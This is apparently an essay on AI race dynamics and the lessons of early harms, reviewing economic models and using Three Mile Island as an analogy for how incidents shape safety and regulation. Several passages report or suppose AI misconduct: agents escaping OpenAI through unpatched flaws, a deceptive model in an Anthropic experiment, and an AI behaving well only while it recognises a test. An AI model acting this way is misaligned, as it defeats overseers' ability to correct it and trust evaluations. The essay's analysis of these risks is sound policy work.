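In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) also lets speed affect risk, and quantifies the difference between racing and coordination. Three laboratories divide their computing power between capability research, safety research, and customers. The model covers the period between AI that automates programming and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge grows with time, so a slower laboratory knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage.

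In Gan's main example, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power devoted to capability research, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1 percent. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, so the figures are not a forecast.

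Gan finds two reasons for the excess speed. Each laboratory bears only a third of the total loss its speed might cause, and each wants to beat the others to the prize. To compare these motives, he calculates how much extra *cumulative hazard*, the sum of the monthly risks, a laboratory would accept to finish a month sooner. If it were moved only by impatience and the neglect of others' losses, it would accept an increase of 0.0075. At the speed of the race, finishing a month sooner adds 0.083, about eleven times as much, and the rest must come from the desire to win.

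This only partly supports Tan's view that the prize drives the race. Gan set the strength of competition so that the laboratories in his model would race at the assumed speed, which builds a large role for competition into the result. That role also shrinks when the danger is lower. Removing the competition first closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and coordination when racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, but only 69 percent when that chance is 25 percent.

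When one laboratory alone adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after the break-ins were unilateral in this way. Gan also expects that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it provides for audits but does not limit speed. Audits could still lead companies to spend more on safety, but in his example, requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research lowers the risk only from 75 to 53.6 percent.

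Perfect openness would work much better. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its own research added, so all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it reaches foreign competitors.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. People in an experiment have much less to lose than a company does, but the finding suggests a risk in punishing only the developer that caused an incident, because a developer that falls behind may take more chances once it is allowed to continue.

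### Adopting a technology before its harms are known

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how much a society without rivals should use a new technology while it is still learning whether the technology is dangerous. In the model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. As long as no disaster occurs, people gradually become more confident that none will.

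Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. In their example, the initial probability that the technology is harmful is 20 percent, and if it is, a disaster occurs after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is harmful falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Under the best policy, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

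A better technology spreads more slowly in the model because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with capability, so faster progress also means a worse disaster. In an appendix, they hold the damage constant instead. Adoption is then much faster, and faster growth speeds it up. They consider growing damage more realistic for AI. That seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation, but the results of 40 and 60 years depend heavily on this assumption.

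In this model, private companies adopt the technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. The EU's AI Act is based on similar logic, with its heaviest duties placed on high-risk uses.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Joshua Gans objects to this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), where he calls it "lab learning" and compares it with learning that requires real use. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the probability of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. People therefore learn the truth if the whole economy adopts the technology, and learn nothing if no one does.

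The next table applies his payoffs to an illustrative case. Using the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts 90 percent as much as the first, and a laboratory has a 50 percent chance of detecting a harmful technology. The entries show the best level of adoption in the first period.

| How society learns | 20% chance of harm | 26% chance of harm |
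|---|---|---|
| It learns nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Through use, adoption reversible | 100% | 100% |
| Through use, adoption irreversible | 69% | 47% |
| In the laboratory, adoption reversible | 100% | 0% |
| In the laboratory, adoption irreversible | 0% | 0% |

At 26 percent, adopting the technology has an expected loss of 0.04 in the first period. If society can learn about the harm only by using the technology, and can stop later, full adoption is still worthwhile because the knowledge gained for the second period outweighs that small loss. If laboratories can find the harm and adoption is irreversible, society should wait even at 20 percent.

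The cases differ in whether the public had to use the AI for its harms to be discovered. A company could have found with a short test that Grok would undress people in photographs. The effect of months of conversation on a lonely teenager is much harder to reproduce in a laboratory, although that difficulty does not justify exposing teenagers to the risk. The 2026 break-ins don't fit neatly into either learning from tests or learning from public use, because they happened during tests and still harmed outsiders. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may help people learn, and they suggest experiments in a few sectors as a subject for future research.

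In a separate working paper on regulation, Gans finds that in many scenarios, rules applied after harm, particularly liability, work better than restrictions imposed in advance. Liability lets regulators use what they have learned from the harm. It works less well if the harm is irreversible or the company cannot pay, and both would be true in the catastrophe in Tan's model.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines the two views in a model where people learn both by using a technology and by waiting. Using it is risky because they cannot undo it, but they are impatient, so waiting also makes them worse off. The paper recommends adaptive speed limits, which let people learn without exposing society to too much risk.

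*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how safety lessons can lose their value as systems become more capable. A fraction e^(−dF) of safety knowledge survives a capability gain of F, so if d is ln 2, half remains after a gain of one unit. If nothing fades and safety research is equally productive at every stage, the best time for extra learning is at the start. If knowledge fades, or stronger models make safety research more productive, it may be better to learn later, but society has less protection in the meantime. A warning shot from a weak system is therefore most useful when the same fault will recur in stronger ones.

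### How far one incident should change a belief

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a single disaster settles whether the technology is dangerous. Smaller incidents leave room for doubt, because even a fairly safe system sometimes fails. Bayes' rule updates the odds that a system is dangerous by multiplying them by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the system were dangerous than if it were safe.

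Suppose that someone puts the chance that a system is dangerous at 20 percent, which is odds of 0.25. A dangerous system causes one incident a year on average, and a safe one causes 0.2. If incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of exactly one in a year is 0.368 for a dangerous system and 0.164 for a safe one. After a year with one incident, the belief is

(0.2 × 0.368) / (0.2 × 0.368 + 0.8 × 0.164) = 0.36

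or 36 percent. After a year without any incident it is 10 percent, and after a year with two it is 74 percent. One incident should therefore worry people without convincing them, while a second within the same year should convince most.

The calculation assumes that people hear of every incident. Suppose that only one in four becomes public, whether the system is dangerous or safe.

| Incidents reported in a year | Belief if all become public | Belief if one in four becomes public |
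|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 17% |
| one | 36% | 51% |

Someone who is unaware of hidden incidents will be too reassured by a quiet year and not worried enough by a reported incident. Better detection causes the opposite mistake in someone who still assumes that most incidents stay hidden. When companies begin to search their records, as Anthropic did in July 2026, that person will move to 51 percent when the right figure is 36 percent.

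Selective secrecy is worse. Suppose the developer of a safe system reports everything, while the developer of a dangerous one reports only a fifth of its incidents. Both then report 0.2 incidents a year on average, so the belief should stay at 20 percent whatever the reports show and however many years they cover. The public could tell the two developers apart only with an independent way of finding incidents, such as outside access to a company's records.

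*Technology Speed Limits*, from June 2026, makes this kind of judgement when it calls the 2023 open letter for a pause in AI development premature because "more powerful AI systems have not caused significant harm". The lawsuits over chatbots and the Grok scandal had already made that claim disputable. OpenAI had also not yet disclosed what its staff had seen agents do in late May, so anyone who relied on public reports in June would have wrongly assumed that nothing had gone wrong there.

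## Three Mile Island and the dispute over whether early harms help

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure, a faulty valve and operators' mistakes partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody died or was injured, but about 140,000 people left the area. Researchers have since had decades to measure the accident's effects. People who expect early AI harms to make the technology safer can cite the reforms that followed, while those who fear a backlash can cite the reactors that American utilities never built.

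### Safer plants

Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter set up the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported on 30 October 1979. The commission recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. Within nine months of the accident, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants.

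*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that by the end of 1980 every American utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined INPO. INPO's staff evaluated plants on site, accredited training programmes and told each utility what had gone wrong at the others. Meanwhile, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pressed for redesigned control rooms, better training and more detailed reports of abnormal events. The industry had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. INPO began as a voluntary body, like the White House accord on AI, but it worked alongside the NRC, which could keep plants shut and in the late 1980s did so for years at several it considered unsafe.

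David and colleagues tested whether performance changed by studying unplanned outages at 47 plants that had entered service before 1976. More than 70 percent of these outages began with a *scram*, a sudden shutdown in which control rods enter the core and stop the reaction. A scram at high power strains the equipment and may lead to a second fault. If scrams become routine, operators may also stop following emergency procedures.

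A simple count of outages per year would exaggerate the improvement, because the plants spent more time out of service after the accident and an idle reactor cannot have an unplanned outage. David and colleagues therefore estimated the risk at each moment while a reactor was running:

risk(t) = λ₀(t) · exp(α + β·x)

Here t is the time since the reactor last started and λ₀(t) is a pattern of risk over time that all plants share. The term x covers circumstances such as how long ago the plant refuelled, and β measures their influence. Each plant has its own α in each period, so a fall in α means the plant became less likely to fail in otherwise similar circumstances. An average fall of 0.67, for example, multiplies the risk by exp(−0.67), or 0.51.

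| Period | Average risk of an unplanned outage (1976–79 = 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 100 | |
| 1980–85 | 80 | 73–87 |
| 1986–91 | 51 | 46–56 |

Most of the improvement came after 1985, when the plants were entering or well into their second decade. Plants usually improve with experience, but those gains normally shrink at about that age, so experience alone is a poor explanation for the acceleration. The timing fits the reforms better, since new instruments, training and inspections took years to put in place. The gains were also concentrated at the riskiest plants, where regulators had the most reason to press for changes. Of the 15 plants with the highest initial risk, 12 improved significantly, compared with 3 of the 15 with the lowest.

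David and colleagues think the reforms may have played a major role but say their results cannot establish this. All 47 plants were American and faced the reforms, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The utilities also had a financial reason to cooperate, because a reactor that stops unexpectedly forces its owner to buy electricity elsewhere. At the 27 plants that improved significantly, the drop in lost operating time saved about $48 million a year. AI developers have less of this incentive when a safety measure only adds cost, as OpenAI's new monitoring did.

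The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* extends the record to 2007. Unplanned scrams fell from more than 500 in 1985 to about 50, even though slightly more reactors were in service by then. Workers' total radiation dose fell by more than 80 percent. The regulator was assessing its own work, but scrams are fairly clear events and hard to conceal.

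Core melts are too rare to count in the same way, so the NRC examines *accident precursors*, events that could have led to a melted core, and estimates how likely each was to do so. According to the NRC, precursors became rarer and less dangerous. These estimates depend on engineers having thought of the ways a reactor can fail, so they are weaker evidence than the fall in scrams.

Other changes may explain some of the later progress. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved at reactors that utilities sold to independent companies after electricity markets were deregulated. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects several problems in this line of research and finds a much smaller effect, which loses statistical significance when data from 2008 and 2009 are excluded. Deregulation in the late 1990s came too late to explain the improvement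 of 1986–91.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022) provides separate evidence that scrutiny helps. It finds that reactors whose operating-licence reviews took 10 percent longer went on to have about 4 percent fewer reportable safety events a month. The relationship holds after controlling for many differences between reactors, though reviewers may have spent longer on plants that differed in unmeasured ways.

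### Fewer plants

Reactor orders began to collapse well before the accident, according to figures in the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors operable at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
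| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 112 |

Utilities cancelled 124 reactor orders in all, 53 of them before 1979. The number of reactors kept rising until 1990 because utilities finished many of the plants they had already started. Someone who looked only at electricity production in the 1980s would have seen a growing industry, even though nobody was ordering new reactors.

*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) gives several economic reasons for the slump. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil shock to about 3 percent by the late 1970s. Utilities usually wanted 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand required, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30 percent more. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, which hurt any project that took a decade to build. A 1978 law opened the way for independent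 power producers, and investors in the new competitive markets had to bear the risk of cost overruns, which utilities had been able to pass on to customers.

France, Germany and Britain also had delays and rising costs without a similar accident at home. Koomey and Hultman accept that Three Mile Island delayed some American plants under construction and raised their costs, but they consider the other causes together more important. They made the same case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* two years later (Hultman and Koomey, 2013).

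Five utilities dropped plans for nine plants after the accident, according to a Time report from the period, *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a sudden, permanent increase in the intensity of safety regulation, after which state and local commissions also disallowed more of the utilities' operating costs. Both changes made owning a reactor less attractive.

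Utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, so the accident did not start the decline. Even without the accident, they probably would not have returned to nuclear power before the mid-1980s, because they had spare generating capacity. Whether they would have returned after that is an open question.

### The fuel burned instead

Without those reactors, power companies burned more fossil fuel, and air pollution from fossil fuel kills people every year. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 estimate by the US National Research Council that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of additional premature deaths from pollution that year. The estimate covers reactors that existed, so it doesn't depend on guessing how many more reactors utilities might have built.

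Any estimate of the harm from reactors that were never built depends on a guess about how many would have been built without the accident. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) concludes that the United States could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths with more nuclear power. It blames the accident for halting progress towards a goal of 1,000 plants by 2000. But utilities had ordered only 259 reactors in total and had almost stopped ordering by 1975, so the accident can account for only part of the gap between that goal and the actual number. The study is also a working paper, and its death toll is best read as the effect of losing a much larger programme than the one the accident could have stopped.

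In a preliminary draft of *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimate that the slowdown in nuclear construction after the 1986 Chernobyl explosion in the Soviet Union led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, 141 million of them in the United States. They warn against taking the global figure literally. American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, so Chernobyl can have caused the estimated American loss only if it kept existing projects from being finished or prevented a recovery that would otherwise have come.

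Fewer reactors also mean fewer chances of a meltdown, a benefit that Makarin and colleagues could not quantify. But they find that the slowdown reduced safety in one way, by keeping older plants running past their planned retirement dates because there were few new ones to replace them. These older plants were more likely to have accidents. AI rules could have a similar effect if they burden new systems and exempt old ones, as the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems partly do.

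The Three Mile Island accident probably made American reactors safer, and the evidence for this is fairly good. It also contributed to the shortage of new reactors, but other causes were already at work and were probably stronger. Whether the public ended up safer overall depends on how much coal the missing reactors would have replaced. For AI, the equivalent loss would be the good that a delayed or withdrawn system would have done, such as the conversations lonely teenagers could no longer have after Character.AI closed its open-ended chat to them.

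### The case for learning from early harms

Some campaigners openly hope for a warning shot. John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has said he hopes for one for which AI is undeniably responsible. Others do not want harm but expect it to do some good, because an incident reveals a fault while the damage is still limited and gives officials a reason to act.

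OpenAI uses the first of these reasons to defend what it calls iterative deployment. It claims that releasing gradually stronger systems lets the company learn from real use, and lets society adapt, before mistakes become too serious. The company also earns money from each release, so it would have a motive to make this argument even if it were weak. The nuclear record supports part of the argument. Many plants had poor training and confusing control rooms, and utilities could correct these problems without waiting for an accident at each reactor.

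This reasoning depends on weak systems having the same faults as strong ones. It also means that users suffer the harm that provides the lesson, which is hardest to defend when those users are teenagers. And OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so gradual public deployment would not have exposed its behaviour. A defender can answer that the break-ins still helped, because they prompted Anthropic to search its own records and find more. That is a good argument for learning from incidents, but it supports careful testing at least as much as early release.

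The evidence for policy windows is mixed. Carter's commission finished its work in seven months, and officials also acted after public harm when they passed California's chatbot laws and the European ban on sexual deepfakes. But Congress passed no safety law after the break-ins, though several drafts were ready. Even a law may leave the main danger in place if it doesn't change the race between developers, because in Tan's model a more harmful disaster gives neither side a reason to let the other win. The best reply is that governments can change the race through liability, and are more likely to consider this after an incident.

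### Why an ambiguous disaster may change few minds

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, finds the hope for warning shots callous. She also thinks hoping for them is poor strategy, because such events usually cause confusion. In her example, an AI that runs hospital equipment decides to let several thousand intensive-care patients die. News of the deaths arrives one hospital at a time. One report cites a power cut and another a bad software update, while one family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. Those who accept the finding may still disagree about what to do.

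Elmore thinks a warning shot works on someone only if they already knew that the kind of evidence it provides would mean AI was dangerous, they recognise that evidence quickly, and the event suggests what to do next. Most of the work must therefore happen beforehand, through campaigning and public education.

Her example of success is ChatGPT. She had studied the debate over whether machines could master human language, so when she saw one hold a conversation, she concluded at once that AI beyond human level would arrive in her lifetime. Her example of failure is an experiment at Anthropic in which a model behaved deceptively. She says many safety researchers had expected such a finding to stop development, but experts argued over whether it was the behaviour they had feared, and development continued. These are one campaigner's observations and do not measure how people in general respond.

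The polls after the 2026 break-ins fit Elmore's argument, since a technical event with no deaths barely moved opinion. Grok's images also fit it, as a contrasting case, because anyone could see what had happened and which company's system had done it. But Elmore gives too much weight to the wider public. California's DMV could stop Cruise without first changing voters' beliefs about AI, and the break-ins persuaded two companies to pause training.

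A sympathetic critic of Elmore argues that preparing for a sudden opportunity differs from slowly persuading everyone. The critic suggests that advocates keep draft laws ready, build relationships with officials and avoid using up their credibility too early. Elmore agrees but replies that someone still has to do the slow work of persuasion, because people without any background will not know what a sudden event means.

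### Bad rules, tired publics and hidden faults

A disaster can also lead to the wrong response. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body that favours nuclear power, complains in its post *What Did We Learn From Three Mile Island?* that some people learned the wrong lessons from the accident. This can happen when a competitor uses public fear to get something it already wanted. Makarin and colleagues report that after Chernobyl, American fossil-fuel interests gave more money to congressional candidates, and their donations became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power. British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions also became much more likely to speak against it, though they showed no greater interest in other safety issues.

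The votes against data centres in November 2026 show that public hostility to AI can produce rules with little bearing on dangerous agents. Europe's ban on sexual deepfakes was better targeted, but it does not cover many of the images that caused the outrage. The American response to Three Mile Island in 1979 is the most convincing answer to the worry that incidents lead to misdirected rules. An inquiry examined the accident before reforms addressed its causes, including operator training and control-room layout. Passing a quick temporary measure, then investigating before making a permanent rule, would reduce the risk of legislating for the wrong problem.

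Strict rules may in turn provoke a backlash. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that the accident led to more regulation and enforcement, and that a Republican Congress then "took aim" at both in the 1990s. If so, the backlash came more than a decade after the accident. Unplanned reactor shutdowns (scrams) were still far below their 1985 level in 2007. Opposition to AI rules came sooner, since Trump was already hostile to state AI laws before the break-ins.

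Habituation is another reason to doubt that small harms prepare people for large ones. Elmore thinks the public has already grown used to chatbots that lie, and that people worry less about each new case because they have heard of similar ones. Leicht, by contrast, expects society to turn against AI as it spreads. The self-driving surveys partly support Leicht, since Americans' trust in fully driverless cars declined over six years of crashes and bad publicity. Habituation may still occur where the harm is less visible. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that repeated incidents can also make officials more willing to act.

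The most serious objection is that repairs can leave faults behind. Before the accident, Three Mile Island's other unit had the lowest estimated risk of an unplanned outage among the 47 reactors, at a quarter of the average. Judged by that measure, it would have ranked as the safest in the sample, even though its cooling system had the same valve flaw that helped destroy the reactor next door.

If a developer trains an AI system until it passes every test prompted by an earlier incident, the system's record may improve in the same misleading way. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, quick fixes remove the warning signs but leave the dangerous goal intact. In a real case, the agents that escaped at OpenAI in September 2026 used flaws that the company's repairs after July had not covered.

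David and colleagues also consider whether utilities might have reduced outages simply by letting reactors run under more abnormal conditions. They think this unlikely in the United States, because safety systems shut a reactor down automatically at set limits and utilities had to report every such shutdown from 1984. A fall in failures is therefore more believable if the company can't adjust the system that records them. For AI, that favours outside evaluators with their own tests and access to a developer's records. Unlike a reactor, though, a capable AI system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, and outside evaluation doesn't remove that danger.

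### When disasters led to international agreements

A national regulator cannot control foreign developers, so some advocates hope that an AI disaster would lead governments to cooperate. A comparison of earlier crises, written with this hope in mind, suggests that five conditions make an agreement more likely:

- an established body with technical expertise can bring governments together;
- the cause is clear;
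- the harm crosses borders;
- the main governments' interests are compatible;
- a workable solution already exists.

| Crisis | What governments agreed | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | no treaty | the harm stayed in one country |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | the Montreal Protocol in 1987 | a UN framework and substitute chemicals were ready |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | two binding conventions within five months | fallout crossed borders and a UN-affiliated agency could draft the texts |
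| Fukushima, 2011 | a non-binding action plan | no political conditions like those of 1986 |
| COVID-19 | a pandemic agreement in 2025 | rivalry and a disputed origin slowed it; the United States stayed out |

The agency in the Chernobyl case was the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Soviet Union already belonged to it, which mattered during the Cold War because neither side would readily have attended a conference organised by the other. The agency's staff also combined nuclear expertise with experience of drafting treaties. A rapid agreement can still be narrow, however. The two conventions dealt with early notification and assistance after an accident but did not require countries to build safer reactors.

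After Chernobyl, nuclear companies around the world founded an association modelled on INPO, which the US industry had set up after Three Mile Island. The new association adopted similar peer inspections and sharing of performance data. An incident can therefore lead to an institution that others copy after a later incident, even if the first one produces no treaty.

AI is poorly prepared on these conditions. No international body combines technical knowledge of frontier models with the standing to bring rival governments together. The 2026 break-ins crossed borders, as the Australian Medicare case shows, but Hugging Face could not identify the attacker until OpenAI came forward. By contrast, investigators could trace radioactive fallout to a Soviet reactor whether or not Moscow admitted it.

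### Which disasters researchers choose

The comparison uses cases that are well documented, confined to identifiable events and often mentioned in debates about AI governance. The cases were also chosen to differ in how much cooperation followed. This is better than studying only successes, because Three Mile Island and Fukushima show that a famous accident need not produce a treaty. But famous cases are still unrepresentative, because a disaster that changed nothing is less likely to become famous.

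The distortion could be large. Suppose that 20 of 100 disasters lead to an international agreement, and that researchers write about 10 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80. In the literature, disasters would then appear to lead to agreements 71 percent of the time (10 of 14), when the real rate is 20 percent. The forgotten cases might also have met several of the five conditions, which would make those conditions much weaker predictors than they seem.

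Hindsight is another problem, because it is easy to say that political interests were compatible once governments have signed a treaty. Yet the Reagan administration's support for strong limits on ozone-depleting chemicals came as a surprise in the mid-1980s. A fair test would record the conditions just after each disaster, before anyone knew the outcome, and would include minor accidents and near misses. With only a few cases and five overlapping conditions, nobody can tell which condition matters most. The comparison calls its findings a rough map and does not claim to predict.

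Statistical studies with larger samples are scarce even for nuclear power. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of econometric studies of how accidents affect nuclear policy and capacity. The best-known AI incidents are also a biased sample, because the Cruise and Grok incidents are well known partly for what regulators did next. No law is named after the Belgian man who died in 2023 after long conversations with a chatbot, and his death is much less well known.
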